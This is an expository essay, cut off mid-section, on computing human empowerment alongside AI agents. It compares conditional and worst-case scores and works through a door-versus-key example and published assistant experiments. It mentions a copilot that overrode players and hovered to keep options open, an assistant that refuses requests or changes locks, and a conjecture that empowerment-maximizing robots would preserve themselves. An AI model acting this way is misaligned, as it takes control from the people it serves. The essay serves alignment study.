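# Conditional and worst-case computation of human empowerment alongside AI agents

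## Measuring a person's power when an AI also acts

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent (a human, an animal or a machine) can influence what happens next. A person who can reliably bring about either of two outcomes has one bit, and a person whose actions make no difference has zero. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed the measure as a general-purpose drive for organisms and robots, reasoning that food, social rank and money all bring more options. AI researchers later applied it to people. An assistant can try to keep a human's empowerment high without knowing what the human wants, and an observer can use the same measure to check whether people are losing influence to automated systems.

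Once an AI acts in the same world, what a person can bring about depends on what the AI does, so computing the person's empowerment requires an assumption about the AI. The conditional computation treats one given AI policy (a rule giving the probability of each action the AI takes in each state) as a fixed part of the environment. The worst-case computation takes the minimum over a set of AI policies. The two can yield very different numbers for the same person in the same situation, and an assistant built to raise one may behave quite differently from an assistant built to raise the other.

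### Channels, capacity and empowerment

The usual setting is a Markov game, a model in which several agents act in a shared world one step at a time. At each step the world is in a state $s$, which records everything relevant, such as where people stand and what is switched on. The person picks an action $a_h$ while the AI picks an action $a_r$ (the $r$ stands for robot). The transition probability $P(s' \mid s, a_h, a_r)$ is the chance that the next state is $s'$. The AI's policy $\pi_r$ gives the probability $\pi_r(a_r \mid s)$ that it takes action $a_r$ in state $s$.

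Leave the AI out for a moment. A person has a lamp and a switch with two positions. Up lights the lamp and down darkens it. Mutual information puts a number on how much of the person's choice shows in the lamp. It is the uncertainty about the lamp, minus whatever uncertainty remains once one knows the switch position:

$$I(A_h; S') = H(S') - H(S' \mid A_h), \qquad H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

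Here $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If the person chooses up and down equally often, there is one bit of uncertainty about the lamp. Knowing the switch position removes all of it, so the mutual information is one bit. If the person chooses up nine times in ten, the lamp is easier to predict and the mutual information drops to 0.47 bits. If the person always leaves the switch up, it is zero, even though the switch still works.

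Channel capacity strips out these habits. It is the largest mutual information that any distribution over actions could produce. For the working lamp it is one bit, whatever the person actually does. If a loose contact makes the lamp come out wrong one time in ten, capacity falls to 0.53 bits. A lamp with no connection to the switch gives zero. Klyubin and colleagues define empowerment as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what its sensors later register. For a person who can see the whole state, and looking one step ahead, that is

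$$E(s) = \max_{p(a_h)} I(A_h; S' \mid s)$$

The distribution that achieves the maximum is used to score the situation, not to predict what anyone will do. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, compare the calculation to removing an agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" of its body.

When every action has exactly one outcome, the formula for empowerment reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the person can reach. The survey *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) illustrates this with a ten-by-ten maze. An agent there can step in four directions or stay put, which gives 3,125 action sequences over five steps, many of them ending in the same cell. Empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) in the most cramped cell to 5.52 bits (46 reachable cells) in the best-placed one. When outcomes are noisy, counting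 them no longer works, and the usual tool is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts with equal probability on every action, repeatedly shifts probability toward the actions whose outcomes differ most from the average, and stops when the answer settles.

The modeler still has to decide what counts as a different outcome and how far ahead to look, and both choices can change the result substantially. In another grid world in the same survey, the agent can push a box. If the agent cannot perceive the box, its empowerment is the same everywhere, but if it can, its empowerment is higher near the box because it can distinguish more outcomes there. A long horizon can also remove differences between locations. If an agent can get from any cell of a maze to any other within 100 steps, every cell has the same empowerment at a 100-step horizon.

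### Where the AI enters the channel

The 2005 model puts everything outside the agent's own sensor and actuator into a single variable, the rest of the system, which would include a second agent. This works as long as the rest of the system responds to each action with definite probabilities. *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization* makes this requirement explicit by maximizing over distributions of actions while holding the distribution of outcomes given actions fixed.

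Now suppose an AI controls a junction box between the switch and the lamp. It can connect the wires straight, cross them so that up turns the lamp off and down turns it on, or disconnect them, which leaves the lamp off. The chance that the lamp lights when the person chooses up depends on what the AI does. Unless that is specified, the channel from the person's choice to the lamp is undefined, and its capacity cannot be computed.

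The conditional computation supplies the missing probabilities from a given AI policy. It averages the AI's action out of the transition probabilities and computes the capacity of what is left:

$$P_{\pi_r}(s' \mid s, a_h) = \sum_{a_r} \pi_r(a_r \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_h, a_r)$$

$$E(s \mid \pi_r) = \max_{p(a_h)} I_{\pi_r}(A_h; S' \mid s)$$

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses this construction over several steps, in a closed-loop form that lets the person react along the way. At the junction box, an AI that always connects the wires straight leaves the person one bit. So does an AI that always crosses them, since a person who knows about the crossing can use the switch upside down. But an AI that secretly tosses a coin each time to choose between straight and crossed leaves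 the person zero bits, because the lamp lights half the time wherever the switch points. Blending two policies can thus reduce capacity from one bit to zero, but it can never raise capacity above the average of the two, because capacity is a convex function of the channel.

The worst-case computation takes a policy set $\Pi$ and reports the lowest conditional value in it:

$$E_{\min}(s \mid \Pi) = \min_{\pi_r \in \Pi} E(s \mid \pi_r)$$

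The worst-case value means little unless one knows which AI policies $\Pi$ contains. If the AI at the junction box must connect the wires either straight or crossed and keep that choice, the worst case is one bit. If it may also choose by coin toss each time, the worst case is zero, even though no new wiring has become possible. Enlarging $\Pi$ can only lower the worst case or leave it unchanged. The order of the minimum and maximum also matters. In this formula the maximum is inside the minimum, so the calculation picks the person's best action distribution separately for each AI policy, as though the person knew which policy the AI was using.

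An intermediate option is to put a probability distribution on the AI's policies and average. Salge and colleagues consider the parallel case of an agent that is unsure what state the world is in. If the agent cannot tell, one blends the channels first and then computes the capacity. If it can tell, one computes each capacity separately and then averages. The first figure is never higher than the second, and partial knowledge gives a figure between them. Suppose the AI is equally likely to be one that always connects the wires straight or one that always crosses them. The person then has zero bits if they cannot tell which AI they have, and one bit if they can. (Over a longer horizon, the person could close that gap by flicking the switch once and looking.) *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) suggests a limited use of averaging to reduce human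 dependence on an AI and protect people if it fails. The AI would assume a small probability that it will turn into an agent that acts at random or even minimizes human power. If the AI at the junction box connects the wires straight nine times in ten and disconnects them the tenth, the person has 0.76 bits, compared with a worst case of zero.

Researchers who study several empowerment-seeking agents have had to settle the same question. Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour*, found that the empowerment of two agents in a grid world depended on how much they interacted and how much information they shared. In *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise*, an agent lost empowerment when it interacted with another agent whose behavior it could not predict accurately, much as the lamp's owner loses one bit of empowerment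 when the AI tosses a coin. As a result, agents that maximized their own empowerment learned to avoid collisions.

In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) instead assume that each agent treats the others' actions as noise and finds the distribution over its own actions that would carry the most information through that noise. The agents revise these distributions in turn until they reach a Nash equilibrium, where none can raise its own empowerment by changing its distribution alone. This gives a definite number, but it assumes that the agents are probing how much they could do, when they actually pick actions that raise their own empowerment or a chosen partner's. The equilibrium distribution therefore seems a poor substitute for a particular AI's actual policy when judging the position of a person beside it, and the person's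 empowerment could be lower than the calculated number if the AI follows a worse policy.

### Counting goals instead of outcomes

Empowerment counts outcomes whether or not anyone would want them. Heitzig and Potham start from goals. A goal, in their 2026 paper, is a set of states in which the person would consider it attained, and the AI works with a broad family of possible goals without trying to guess which one the person holds. The goal-attainment capability $C_h(s,g)$ is the discounted probability that the person would reach goal $g$ from state $s$ if they pursued it:

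$$C_h(s,g) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g \\ 0 & \text{if the game has ended outside } g \\ \gamma_h\, \mathbb{E}\,[\,C_h(s',g)\,] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The discount factor $\gamma_h$ makes later success count for less, and setting it to 1 gives the plain probability of success. The expectation is over what happens next when the person pursues $g$ and the AI follows $\pi_r$, so capability is already a conditional computation. The calculation uses the same AI policy for every goal.

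Individual power adds up the capabilities:

$$W_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_h(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, derive this form from a list of axioms. Under two of these axioms, neither relabeling the goals nor adding an unreachable goal changes the result. Another axiom, a preference for reliability, requires the exponent $\zeta$ to be above 1, and they argue that 2 is the natural choice. They illustrate the exponent's effect by comparing a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. With $\zeta = 2$, the certain outcomes contribute $1 + 1 = 2$, which is one bit. The tosses make four outcomes reachable with probability one half each, so they contribute $4 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 1$, which is zero bits. With $\zeta = 1$, the two choices would tie.

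If a person can secure any one of $k$ goals for certain and has no chance at the rest, the sum is $k$ and individual power is $\log_2 k$ bits. That matches deterministic empowerment whenever each reachable outcome is a goal of its own. Noise pulls the two measures apart, as the junction box shows. Take "lit" and "dark" as the two goals, with $\zeta = 2$, no discounting, and a person who knows the AI's policy and makes the best of it:

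| AI policy | Empowerment (bits) | Individual power (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Always straight | 1 | 1 |
| Always crossed | 1 | 1 |
| Straight nine times in ten, otherwise disconnected | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Always disconnected | 0 | 0 |
| Secret coin toss between straight and crossed | 0 | −1 |

The last two rows have equal empowerment because the switch does nothing in either. Individual power is higher for the dead lamp, because someone who wants darkness is sure to get it. The measure therefore counts some good luck as power. The 2025 version can also produce negative values. The 2026 paper excludes them by requiring every state, including the present one, to belong to at least one possible goal.

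Calculating individual power also requires a model of how people act on their goals, and individual power drops if they make mistakes. Suppose the wiring is straight but the person picks the wrong switch position one time in ten. Individual power falls to 0.70 bits, while empowerment stays at one bit because it doesn't depend on the person's skill.

A worst-case version of individual power takes the minimum of $W_h$ over a policy set, as before. At the junction box, with coin tosses allowed, that minimum is the −1 in the last row. Taking the minimum for each goal separately and then adding the results would give −2 bits, because the imagined AI could disconnect the lamp when the person wants light and toss coins when the person wants darkness. This harsher test assumes an adversary that knows the person's goal.

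### Measuring power and maximizing it

An outsider could compute any of these numbers for an AI that already exists. Making one of them the AI's objective is a different matter. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, do both in one study. They write a user's empowerment as a function of the assistant's policy and train the assistant to find the policy that makes the user's total over an episode as large as possible. They then compute the same quantity for a bystander whom the assistant has no instruction to help, and compare it with what the bystander would have had beside a reference assistant, for instance one that acts at random. For the bystander the number is purely a measurement. For the user, the policy being scored is also the policy being chosen. (Their version uses mutual information under people's actual behavior, without the maximum, so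 a user with rigid habits can score low even with many options open.)

A person's power at one moment depends on what the AI does afterwards. An AI that chooses today's action by calculating how much power that person will have tomorrow must therefore consult its own plan for tomorrow, which is part of what it is deciding. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a robot policy based on their measures influences the robot's own effective reward, so the designer has to solve for a policy whose score depends on the policy itself. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that empowerment or individual power is by itself a safe objective. They recommend using a related statistic, which an operator could estimate from interaction logs, only for monitoring, because "rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement".

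A worst-case score does not have this loop. The minimum over $\Pi$ is the same whichever policy in $\Pi$ the AI intends to follow, so an AI maximizing the score cannot raise it by planning to be helpful later. It can raise the score only by changing the state of the world or by making a commitment. A commitment is a binding restriction on the AI's later actions that the person knows about, and it removes policies from $\Pi$.

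## A worked example of an assistant that controls a door

What an assistant sets up to raise a person's empowerment can depend on the assumption made about its later behavior. The game below is invented for illustration, not taken from a published experiment, and is small enough to work out by hand.

A person stands in room A and can always walk to room B. Rooms C and D are behind locked doors. Before the person moves, the assistant sets up one of two designs. In design 1 (the door service), the assistant keeps control of both doors and opens either one on request. In design 2 (the key), the assistant gives the person a key to C, and D stays locked. The person then makes one move. They can stay in A, walk to B, or try to enter C or D. If an attempt fails, they remain in A.

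Only the room where the person ends up counts as an outcome. If the state also recorded failed requests, making a request that the assistant refused would count as an effect on the world and add to the person's empowerment.

As long as the assistant follows a fixed rule, every action has a definite result, so each score is the base-2 logarithm of the number of rooms the person can end up in. If the assistant grants every request, the person can reach four rooms with the door service, which is 2 bits, and three with the key, which is $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$ bits. We now add a second policy to the policy set, under which the assistant refuses every request. Under this policy, the person can reach only A and B with the door service, which is 1 bit. The key's score stays the same because the person already holds the key.

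| | Door service (bits) | Key (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional score, obliging assistant | 2 | 1.585 |
| Conditional score, refusing assistant | 1 | 1.585 |
| Worst-case score over both policies | 1 | 1.585 |

If each room is also a possible goal and the person makes no mistakes, individual power has the same values, so the reversal between the first row and the last occurs with either measure.

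### What each assistant would build

An assistant that maximizes the conditional score sets up the door service if it expects to grant the person's later requests, while one that maximizes the worst-case score hands over the key. Both use the same model of the building and aim to leave the person with many options. They differ only in which of their own later policies they take into account.

The first choice depends on what the assistant expects itself to do later. If it expected to refuse requests, its conditional score for the door service would be 1 bit, and it too would hand over the key. An assistant that can choose its later policy along with the design will pick the door service and plan to grant requests, since that combination scores highest. The score of 2 bits is accurate only if the assistant follows that plan.

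Suppose the assistant also had a key to D and could give the person both keys. The person could then reach all four rooms without asking anyone, and the score would be 2 bits under either computation. With the door service, the conditional score is also 2 bits, but the worst-case score is 1 bit. An assistant maximizing the conditional score therefore has no reason to prefer giving the person the keys over having them ask every time, because that score doesn't measure how much the person depends on the assistant's goodwill.

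The worst-case score has a matching gap. If the assistant does nothing and both doors stay shut, the person has A and B, which is 1 bit. The door service has the same worst-case score, so an assistant that maximizes this score gains nothing by offering to open doors, even if it would honor every request for years. The same is true of any help that consists of continued cooperation, such as translating a conversation or guiding someone through an unfamiliar city. Such help can raise the worst-case score only if it leaves behind something the person can use alone, or if a commitment first removes refusal from the policy set.

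Published experiments include designs similar to both of these. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, built a grid world in which a door stays open only while a helping agent stands on a switch. They rewarded the helper for the range of states another agent could reach, conditional on the helper's own actions. The helper learned to stand on the switch and let the other agent through when it had a long look-ahead and put enough weight on the future, but it learned no coordinated behavior with a short look-ahead and little weight on the future. That reward would not favor wedging the door open over standing on the switch, provided the helper stays on the switch.

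The gridworld in Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper is closer to the key option. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of the human's way. It used a conditional measure, which scores the robot's actual policy, so such a measure does not always lead to dependence. Unlocking the door was how the human gained access to more cells. The two computations conflict only when the lasting option offers less than the assistant could provide by staying involved, as the single key does in this example.

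### Allowing for an assistant that may refuse

Between full trust and the worst case lies a hedged score, which gives some probability to the assistant failing. Let the assistant turn out to be a permanent refuser with probability $e$. The door service is then worth 2 bits with probability $1-e$ and 1 bit with probability $e$:

$$(1-e)\cdot 2 + e\cdot 1 = 2 - e$$

The key is worth 1.585 bits either way. The preference switches where $2 - e = \log_2 3$, at $e \approx 0.415$. The assistant sets up the door service when $e$ is below this value and hands over the key when $e$ is above it.

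That threshold is high. An assistant that gave itself a 10 percent chance of becoming a refuser would score the door service at 1.9 bits and still choose it. The threshold rises when the assistant can offer more doors. With fourteen doors on request instead of two, the door service is worth 4 bits when it works and 1 when it doesn't, so the chance of refusal would have to exceed about 80 percent for a single key to score higher. A small hedge of the kind Heitzig and Potham suggest may therefore leave the design unchanged.

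A small risk can grow over time. Suppose an assistant that has worked so far has a 1 percent chance each day of becoming a permanent refuser. The chance that it has become one passes 0.415 on day 54, and from then on the key has the higher expected score. All the figures above describe a single move from room A. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that, unlike their own comparisons, a deployed objective would combine scores over all the states a policy visits, which can change the result. In this game, an assistant that gives enough weight to later months would hand over the key on the first day.

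The formula $2 - e$ averages two separate scores, so it applies to a person who learns which assistant they face before choosing an action. Klyubin and colleagues call such an average contextual empowerment and interpret it as the capacity of a channel with side information that both the sender and the receiver know. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* (Chen and Prokopenko, 2025) computes one for a lattice of magnetic spins. Each spin can flip or stay as it is, and it senses only its energy relative to its four neighbors. When the neighbors split evenly between up and down, flipping changes nothing the spin can sense, so its empowerment is zero. Otherwise its empowerment is one bit. The average in bits therefore equals the probability of an uneven split. The average for the door service has the same form, with scores of 2 bits and 1 bit instead of 1 and 0.

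If the person must make their one move without knowing whether the assistant will refuse, the two channels combine into one, as they did with the lamp. A request for C then leads to C with probability $1-e$ and leaves the person in A with probability $e$, and likewise for D. Information is lost because the person can end up in A either by choosing to stay or because the assistant refused.

The capacity of this blended channel has an exact formula. At the best mix of actions, each action's outcome distribution differs from the overall one by the same amount, measured in bits, and that amount is the capacity. Solving this condition gives

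$$C(e) = 1 + \log_2\!\left(1 + 2^{-h(e)/(1-e)}\right), \qquad h(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

where $h(e)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about which assistant the person has. At $e = 0.1$ the capacity is 1.76 bits, compared with 1.9 for the average of the separate scores. The blended figure can never exceed that average, and a lemma in *Universal communication part II* (2012) also limits how far below it the blended figure can fall. The gap is at most the entropy of the distribution over channels, which is 0.47 bits here, so the capacity had to lie between 1.43 and 1.9.

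Because the blended score is lower, the key becomes the better option at a smaller $e$, about 0.227. Individual power gives another result. A person who wants C will ask for it whether or not they know the assistant's type, and succeeds with probability $1-e$. With the exponent $\zeta = 2$ and no discounting, the four goal-attainment capabilities 1, 1, $1-e$ and $1-e$ give an individual power of $\log_2(2 + 2(1-e)^2)$.

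| How the chance of refusal enters | Door service at $e = 0.1$ (bits) | Key wins when $e$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two empowerment scores | 1.90 | 0.415 |
| Individual power from averaged capabilities | 1.86 | 0.293 |
| Empowerment of the blended channel | 1.76 | 0.227 |

An assistant with a one-in-three chance of becoming a refuser would set up the door service under the first rule and hand over the key under the other two. Besides the probability of failure, the designer of a hedged score therefore has to specify what the person will know and whether to average before or after taking the capacity or the logarithm.

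### Widening the policy set

So far, the worst the assistant could do was refuse. The worst-case score favored the key because refusal has no effect on a key already in someone's pocket. The results change with the policy set. Each row in the table below adds to what the assistant may do in the rows above it.

| What the assistant may do | Door service, worst case (bits) | Key, worst case (bits) |
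|---|---|---|
| Oblige | 2 | 1.585 |
| Always refuse one particular door | 1.585 | 1.585 |
| Refuse both doors | 1 | 1.585 |
| Bar the way to B | 0 | 1 |
| Change the lock on C | 0 | 0 |

In the last row the assistant can bar every exit. The person stays in A whatever they try, so their actions carry no information. Both designs fall to 0 bits, and the worst-case score no longer ranks them. The score would give an assistant that could really do all these things no reason to hand over the key, run the door service or even leave the doors as it found them.

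The zeros correctly describe the person's position, because an unrestrained assistant that controls every exit can take away any power the person has. The score fails only as a guide to choosing between the two designs, since the key still protects the person against an assistant that refuses requests but does not change locks. If the assistant had the option, it could also raise its score by giving up some of its own control. Permanently removing the bar on the way to B would bring either design back up to 1 bit.

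If the assistant broke ties between worst-case scores by choosing the design with the higher conditional score under an obliging policy, it would set up the door service rather than the key. Enlarging the policy set out of suspicion would then have led back to the design that relies most on the assistant's goodwill. Comparing the designs policy by policy doesn't show which is better overall, because the door service is better under an obliging assistant and the key is better under one that merely refuses.

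The second row of the table shows that smaller differences matter too. If the assistant can refuse one door but never both, and must stick to its choice, the designs tie at 1.585 bits. If it may instead toss a coin at each request to decide which door to refuse, it still never refuses both at once, but a request for either door succeeds half the time. The blended-channel formula with $e = 0.5$ then gives the door service 1.32 bits, less than the key provides.

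Robust planning also depends on a set chosen in advance. The planner considers a set of possible transition probabilities, called the uncertainty set, and looks for the plan with the highest worst-case return over it. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that researchers commonly assume this set decomposes over states or over state-action pairs. In the door game, treating the two requests separately would remove the limit of one refused door. The assistant could then refuse both C and D, and the worst case for the door service would drop from 1.585 bits to 1. This assumption makes the calculation easier, but it could change which design the assistant builds.

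*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes the uncertainty set as containing every transition probability that is plausible, for example given a historical dataset. That criterion is reasonable for a door motor that sometimes jams, but less convincing for an assistant. If an assistant has opened doors a thousand times, that is good evidence that it doesn't habitually refuse, but weaker evidence about what it will do after a software update, or once it has something to gain from keeping a door shut. Someone has to decide whether to include those cases in the policy set, and in this game that decision determines whether the person gets the key.

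## Assistants and game characters that act on a person's empowerment

An assistant that acts to raise a person's empowerment has to estimate it several steps ahead, which requires an assumption about what the assistant itself will do during those steps. It can assume that it will stand still, move at random or follow the policy it is currently learning. Researchers who built robots, copilots and game characters around human empowerment have used all three assumptions, often without discussing them. In several cases, readers have to infer the choice from an algorithm or a remark about a figure.

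### A robot in front of a laser

In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) looked for guidelines that a robot could follow without understanding words such as "harm". Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws tell a robot to protect humans, obey them and preserve itself. Salge and Polani propose that the robot maximize human empowerment as a rough counterpart to protection. For obedience, they use human-to-robot transfer empowerment, the capacity of the channel from the human's actions to the robot's sensors. For self-preservation, they use the robot's own empowerment.

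One way to calculate human empowerment is to treat the robot as part of the human's environment, which makes the computation conditional. In one simulation, a laser beam stops a person from crossing a room, but the robot can stand in the beam unharmed. A map shows the person's empowerment for every position the robot might take. Empowerment is highest where the robot's body blocks the laser and low where the robot is right next to the person and gets in the way. Far from the person, the robot's exact position makes no difference. A robot that moves toward higher values on this map will walk into the beam and let the person through.

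Each point on the map corresponds to a single robot position, which implies that the robot stays there throughout the person's possible movements. The high score for blocking the beam is therefore correct only if the robot keeps blocking it.

In another simulation, the robot copies the person's direction of movement whenever it has a clear line of sight. The map shows high transfer empowerment from the person to the robot where the robot can see the person and is far enough away to avoid a safety shutdown, because the person can then steer it. Which movement the robot makes in response to each gesture doesn't matter, as long as it is consistent. This calculation includes a responsive robot policy, though the researchers wrote it by hand.

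Salge and Polani acknowledge that they have not considered true multi-agent empowerment. Their calculation is open-loop: it fixes each sequence of human actions in advance, so the person cannot react along the way. This can understate what a person can do beside an AI. The lamp's owner can find out whether the wires are straight or crossed by flicking the switch and looking. An open-loop calculation of the lamp's final state leaves this out and gives the owner zero bits if both wirings are equally likely.

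They also conjecture that a robot maximizing human empowerment over a long enough horizon would preserve itself and stay responsive without separate incentives, because a broken robot cannot help anyone later. This argument depends on the conditional score. If the policy set includes doing nothing, the person's worst case with a working robot is no better than with a broken one, so a robot maximizing the worst case would not have this reason to protect itself.

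### Random rollouts on a grid and in a lunar lander

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, tested the idea with real users, which they believe nobody had successfully done before. AvE stands for "assistance via empowerment". Their assistant learns by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and shifts toward those that earn more reward. The reward has two parts:

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c_{\text{emp}} \cdot E_{\text{human}}$$

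The original reward covers general aims such as avoiding collisions, and the coefficient $c_{\text{emp}}$ sets how much the person's estimated empowerment counts.

In Du and colleagues' first experiment, heavy blocks trap a simulated person on a grid. The person heads straight for a goal that the assistant cannot see, and only the assistant can move the blocks. The assistant estimates the person's empowerment by sampling 1,000 trajectories from the current state and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct final states. They compared this assistant with one that infers the goal from the person's movements. They ran 100 trials with random goals in each scenario and counted a trial as failed if the person had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps. The table gives the success rate, followed by the average number of steps in the successful trials.

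| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the center |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, neither correct | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Infers the goal from all cells | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Raises empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |

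Goal inference failed when the assistant was wrong or unsure about the goal and moved a block onto it. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence, so the two remained stuck. This never happened with the empowerment assistant, but people took longer to reach the goal. When the assistant had a short, correct list of possible goals, inferring the goal was clearly better.

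Du and colleagues do not state what the assistant does during the 1,000 trajectories. The count of final states includes the positions of the blocks, which the person cannot move, so the blocks can add to the count only if the assistant also moves. Some of the variety would then come from the assistant, and a person locked in a single cell could receive a high score because blocks were moving elsewhere.

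Counting states was too slow for training alongside real people, and it makes little sense when positions are continuous. Du and colleagues instead rolled out several trajectories of random actions from the current state and measured the variance of their end states. In the gridworld, using this proxy lowered the success rate by only one percentage point. But variance measures how much outcomes differ, regardless of the cause. At the lamp, the variance is the same whether a person flips a working switch at random or an AI secretly tosses a coin to choose the wiring, although the coin toss leaves the person with no empowerment. The proxy is a reasonable substitute only where the noise is small and about equal in every state.

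The experiment with people used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. A copilot shared the controls and could override the player's commands. It received a reward for landing in the right place but could not see where that was, and had to rely on the player's last 20 inputs. The empowerment bonus, weighted by 0.001, was the variance of the craft's final position over ten random trajectories.

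Du and colleagues first paired copilots with simulated pilots that had various handicaps. When the pilot chose a wrong action 30 percent of the time, the craft landed successfully in 8.5 percent of games with an ordinary copilot and 30.7 percent with one trained with the bonus. When the pilot tended to repeat its previous action, the bonus made almost no difference (38.4 percent without it, 37.3 percent with it). Twenty people then played 50 games with each type of copilot. Their average success rate was 17 percent with the ordinary copilot and 33 percent with the one trained with the bonus.

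The survey gives weaker evidence that people felt more in control. Participants rated their control over the craft at 4.7 out of 7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions. The only difference that remained significant was that the copilot made parts of the task easier. Participants' comments suggest that it steadied the craft but gave them somewhat less control of the left and right thrusters.

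When the bonus had too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, which prevented the landing. A craft can reach many more places while flying than after it lands, so the bonus works against the player's goal of landing.

The random rollouts also explain why the copilot was not penalized for overriding the player. They measure how far the craft could travel under random commands, whoever gives them, so the result would be the same even if the copilot ignored the player completely. A conditional computation that included such a copilot's actual policy in the channel would have given the player zero bits of empowerment.

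### Scoring the policy the assistant is learning

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, put the assistant's policy into the score. They define effective empowerment as

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_h, \pi_r) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(A_{h,t};\, S^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi_h$ is the person's policy, $A_{h,t}$ is the person's action at step $t$, and $S^+$ is a state some random number of steps later. Both the person and the assistant follow their current policies. This is a conditional computation without the maximum over the person's actions, and Yang and colleagues use the same kind of quantity. The discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later terms in the sum and also sets how far ahead $S^+$ tends to lie.

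Calculating this directly would require the probability of every future state. Myers and colleagues avoid that with contrastive learning. A neural network receives a state, the actions taken there and a batch of possible future states, and it learns to pick out the one that really followed. A second network does the same without seeing what the person did. After training, the difference between their scores for a future state $s^+$ is, up to a constant,

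$$\log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a_r, a_h)}{P(s^+ \mid s, a_r)}$$

The ratio is large when the person's action makes the future much easier to recognize. Its average over experience estimates the mutual information between the person's action and the future. The assistant receives the ratio as a reward, and the networks keep learning from new experience as the assistant's policy changes.

Both probabilities in the ratio depend on the assistant's present action $a_r$, although the definition averages over it. Including $a_r$ improved learning significantly, especially on grids with many blocks. It also changes what the score measures, because the estimator treats the assistant's present action as known even if the person has no way of seeing it. In the earlier example, an AI secretly tosses a coin to choose the wiring of the lamp. Given the result of the toss, the switch position determines the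 light, so the estimate is one bit for a person who uses both switch positions equally often. Under the definition, which averages over the toss, the person has zero.

Myers and colleagues also prove a link between effective empowerment and how well people do by their own standards:

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}(\pi_h, \pi_r)} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\, J_{\pi_r}(\pi_h)$$

$J$ is the person's average reward with this assistant, taken over all the rewards the person might be pursuing, on a scale from 0 to 1. $e$ is about 2.718, and $\beta$ describes how strongly the person favors better actions. The theorem assumes that the person chooses each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its expected value, that the possible rewards are spread evenly over the states of the world, that every state remains reachable, and that the horizon is long enough. Without such assumptions, high empowerment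 may not serve a person's goals at all.

The inequality gives a lower bound on the person's average reward. If effective empowerment is 1 (measured with natural logarithms) and $\beta$ is 10, the average reward is at least 0.27. If $\beta$ is 100, the bound drops to 0.027, so the guarantee is weaker for people who choose more reliably. An assistant with a larger bound may also give the person less reward than one with a smaller bound.

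Over a very long horizon, a single action has hardly any direct effect on the final state of the world. In the proof, the action still carries information about the distant future because it reveals which reward the person is pursuing, and that reward shapes everything they do later. Part of the measured influence is therefore evidence about the person's intentions.

Both sides of the inequality refer to the same assistant policy, and the proof assumes that the person responds specifically to that policy. If the assistant later became obstructive, effective empowerment and average reward could both fall without violating the theorem. The bound does not indicate how far they would fall.

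Myers and colleagues tested their assistant on the block gridworld and on Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. On grids with two blocks, it eventually did about as well as AvE but learned more slowly. With more blocks, up to ten, it earned considerably more reward than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random. In Overcooked, the human was a program that other researchers had trained to imitate play. The table shows the average reward in three kitchens.

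| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In Coordination Ring, the assistant learned to wait until the human had put an onion in a pot and then add one to the same pot, even though another pot was nearly full and filling it might well have produced a dish sooner. Following the human raised effective empowerment because the human's choice of pot then had more effect on what happened next. As with the robot that mirrors a person's movements, the human gains influence because the assistant responds predictably, and would lose that influence if the response changed.

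A shortsighted version of the assistant, which took whichever action was most empowering at the current step, did far worse on the grid. None of these experiments involved real people.

### A coding assistant trained on predictable text

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. These assistants often start well but then continue past a point where the programmer had a decision to make. The paper's method, Empower, trains the assistant to stop at that point.

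It starts from finished programs. The method cuts a program off at a random point and has to decide how much of the following text the assistant should learn to supply. It takes the longest continuation whose probability, as a language model estimates it, stays above a threshold:

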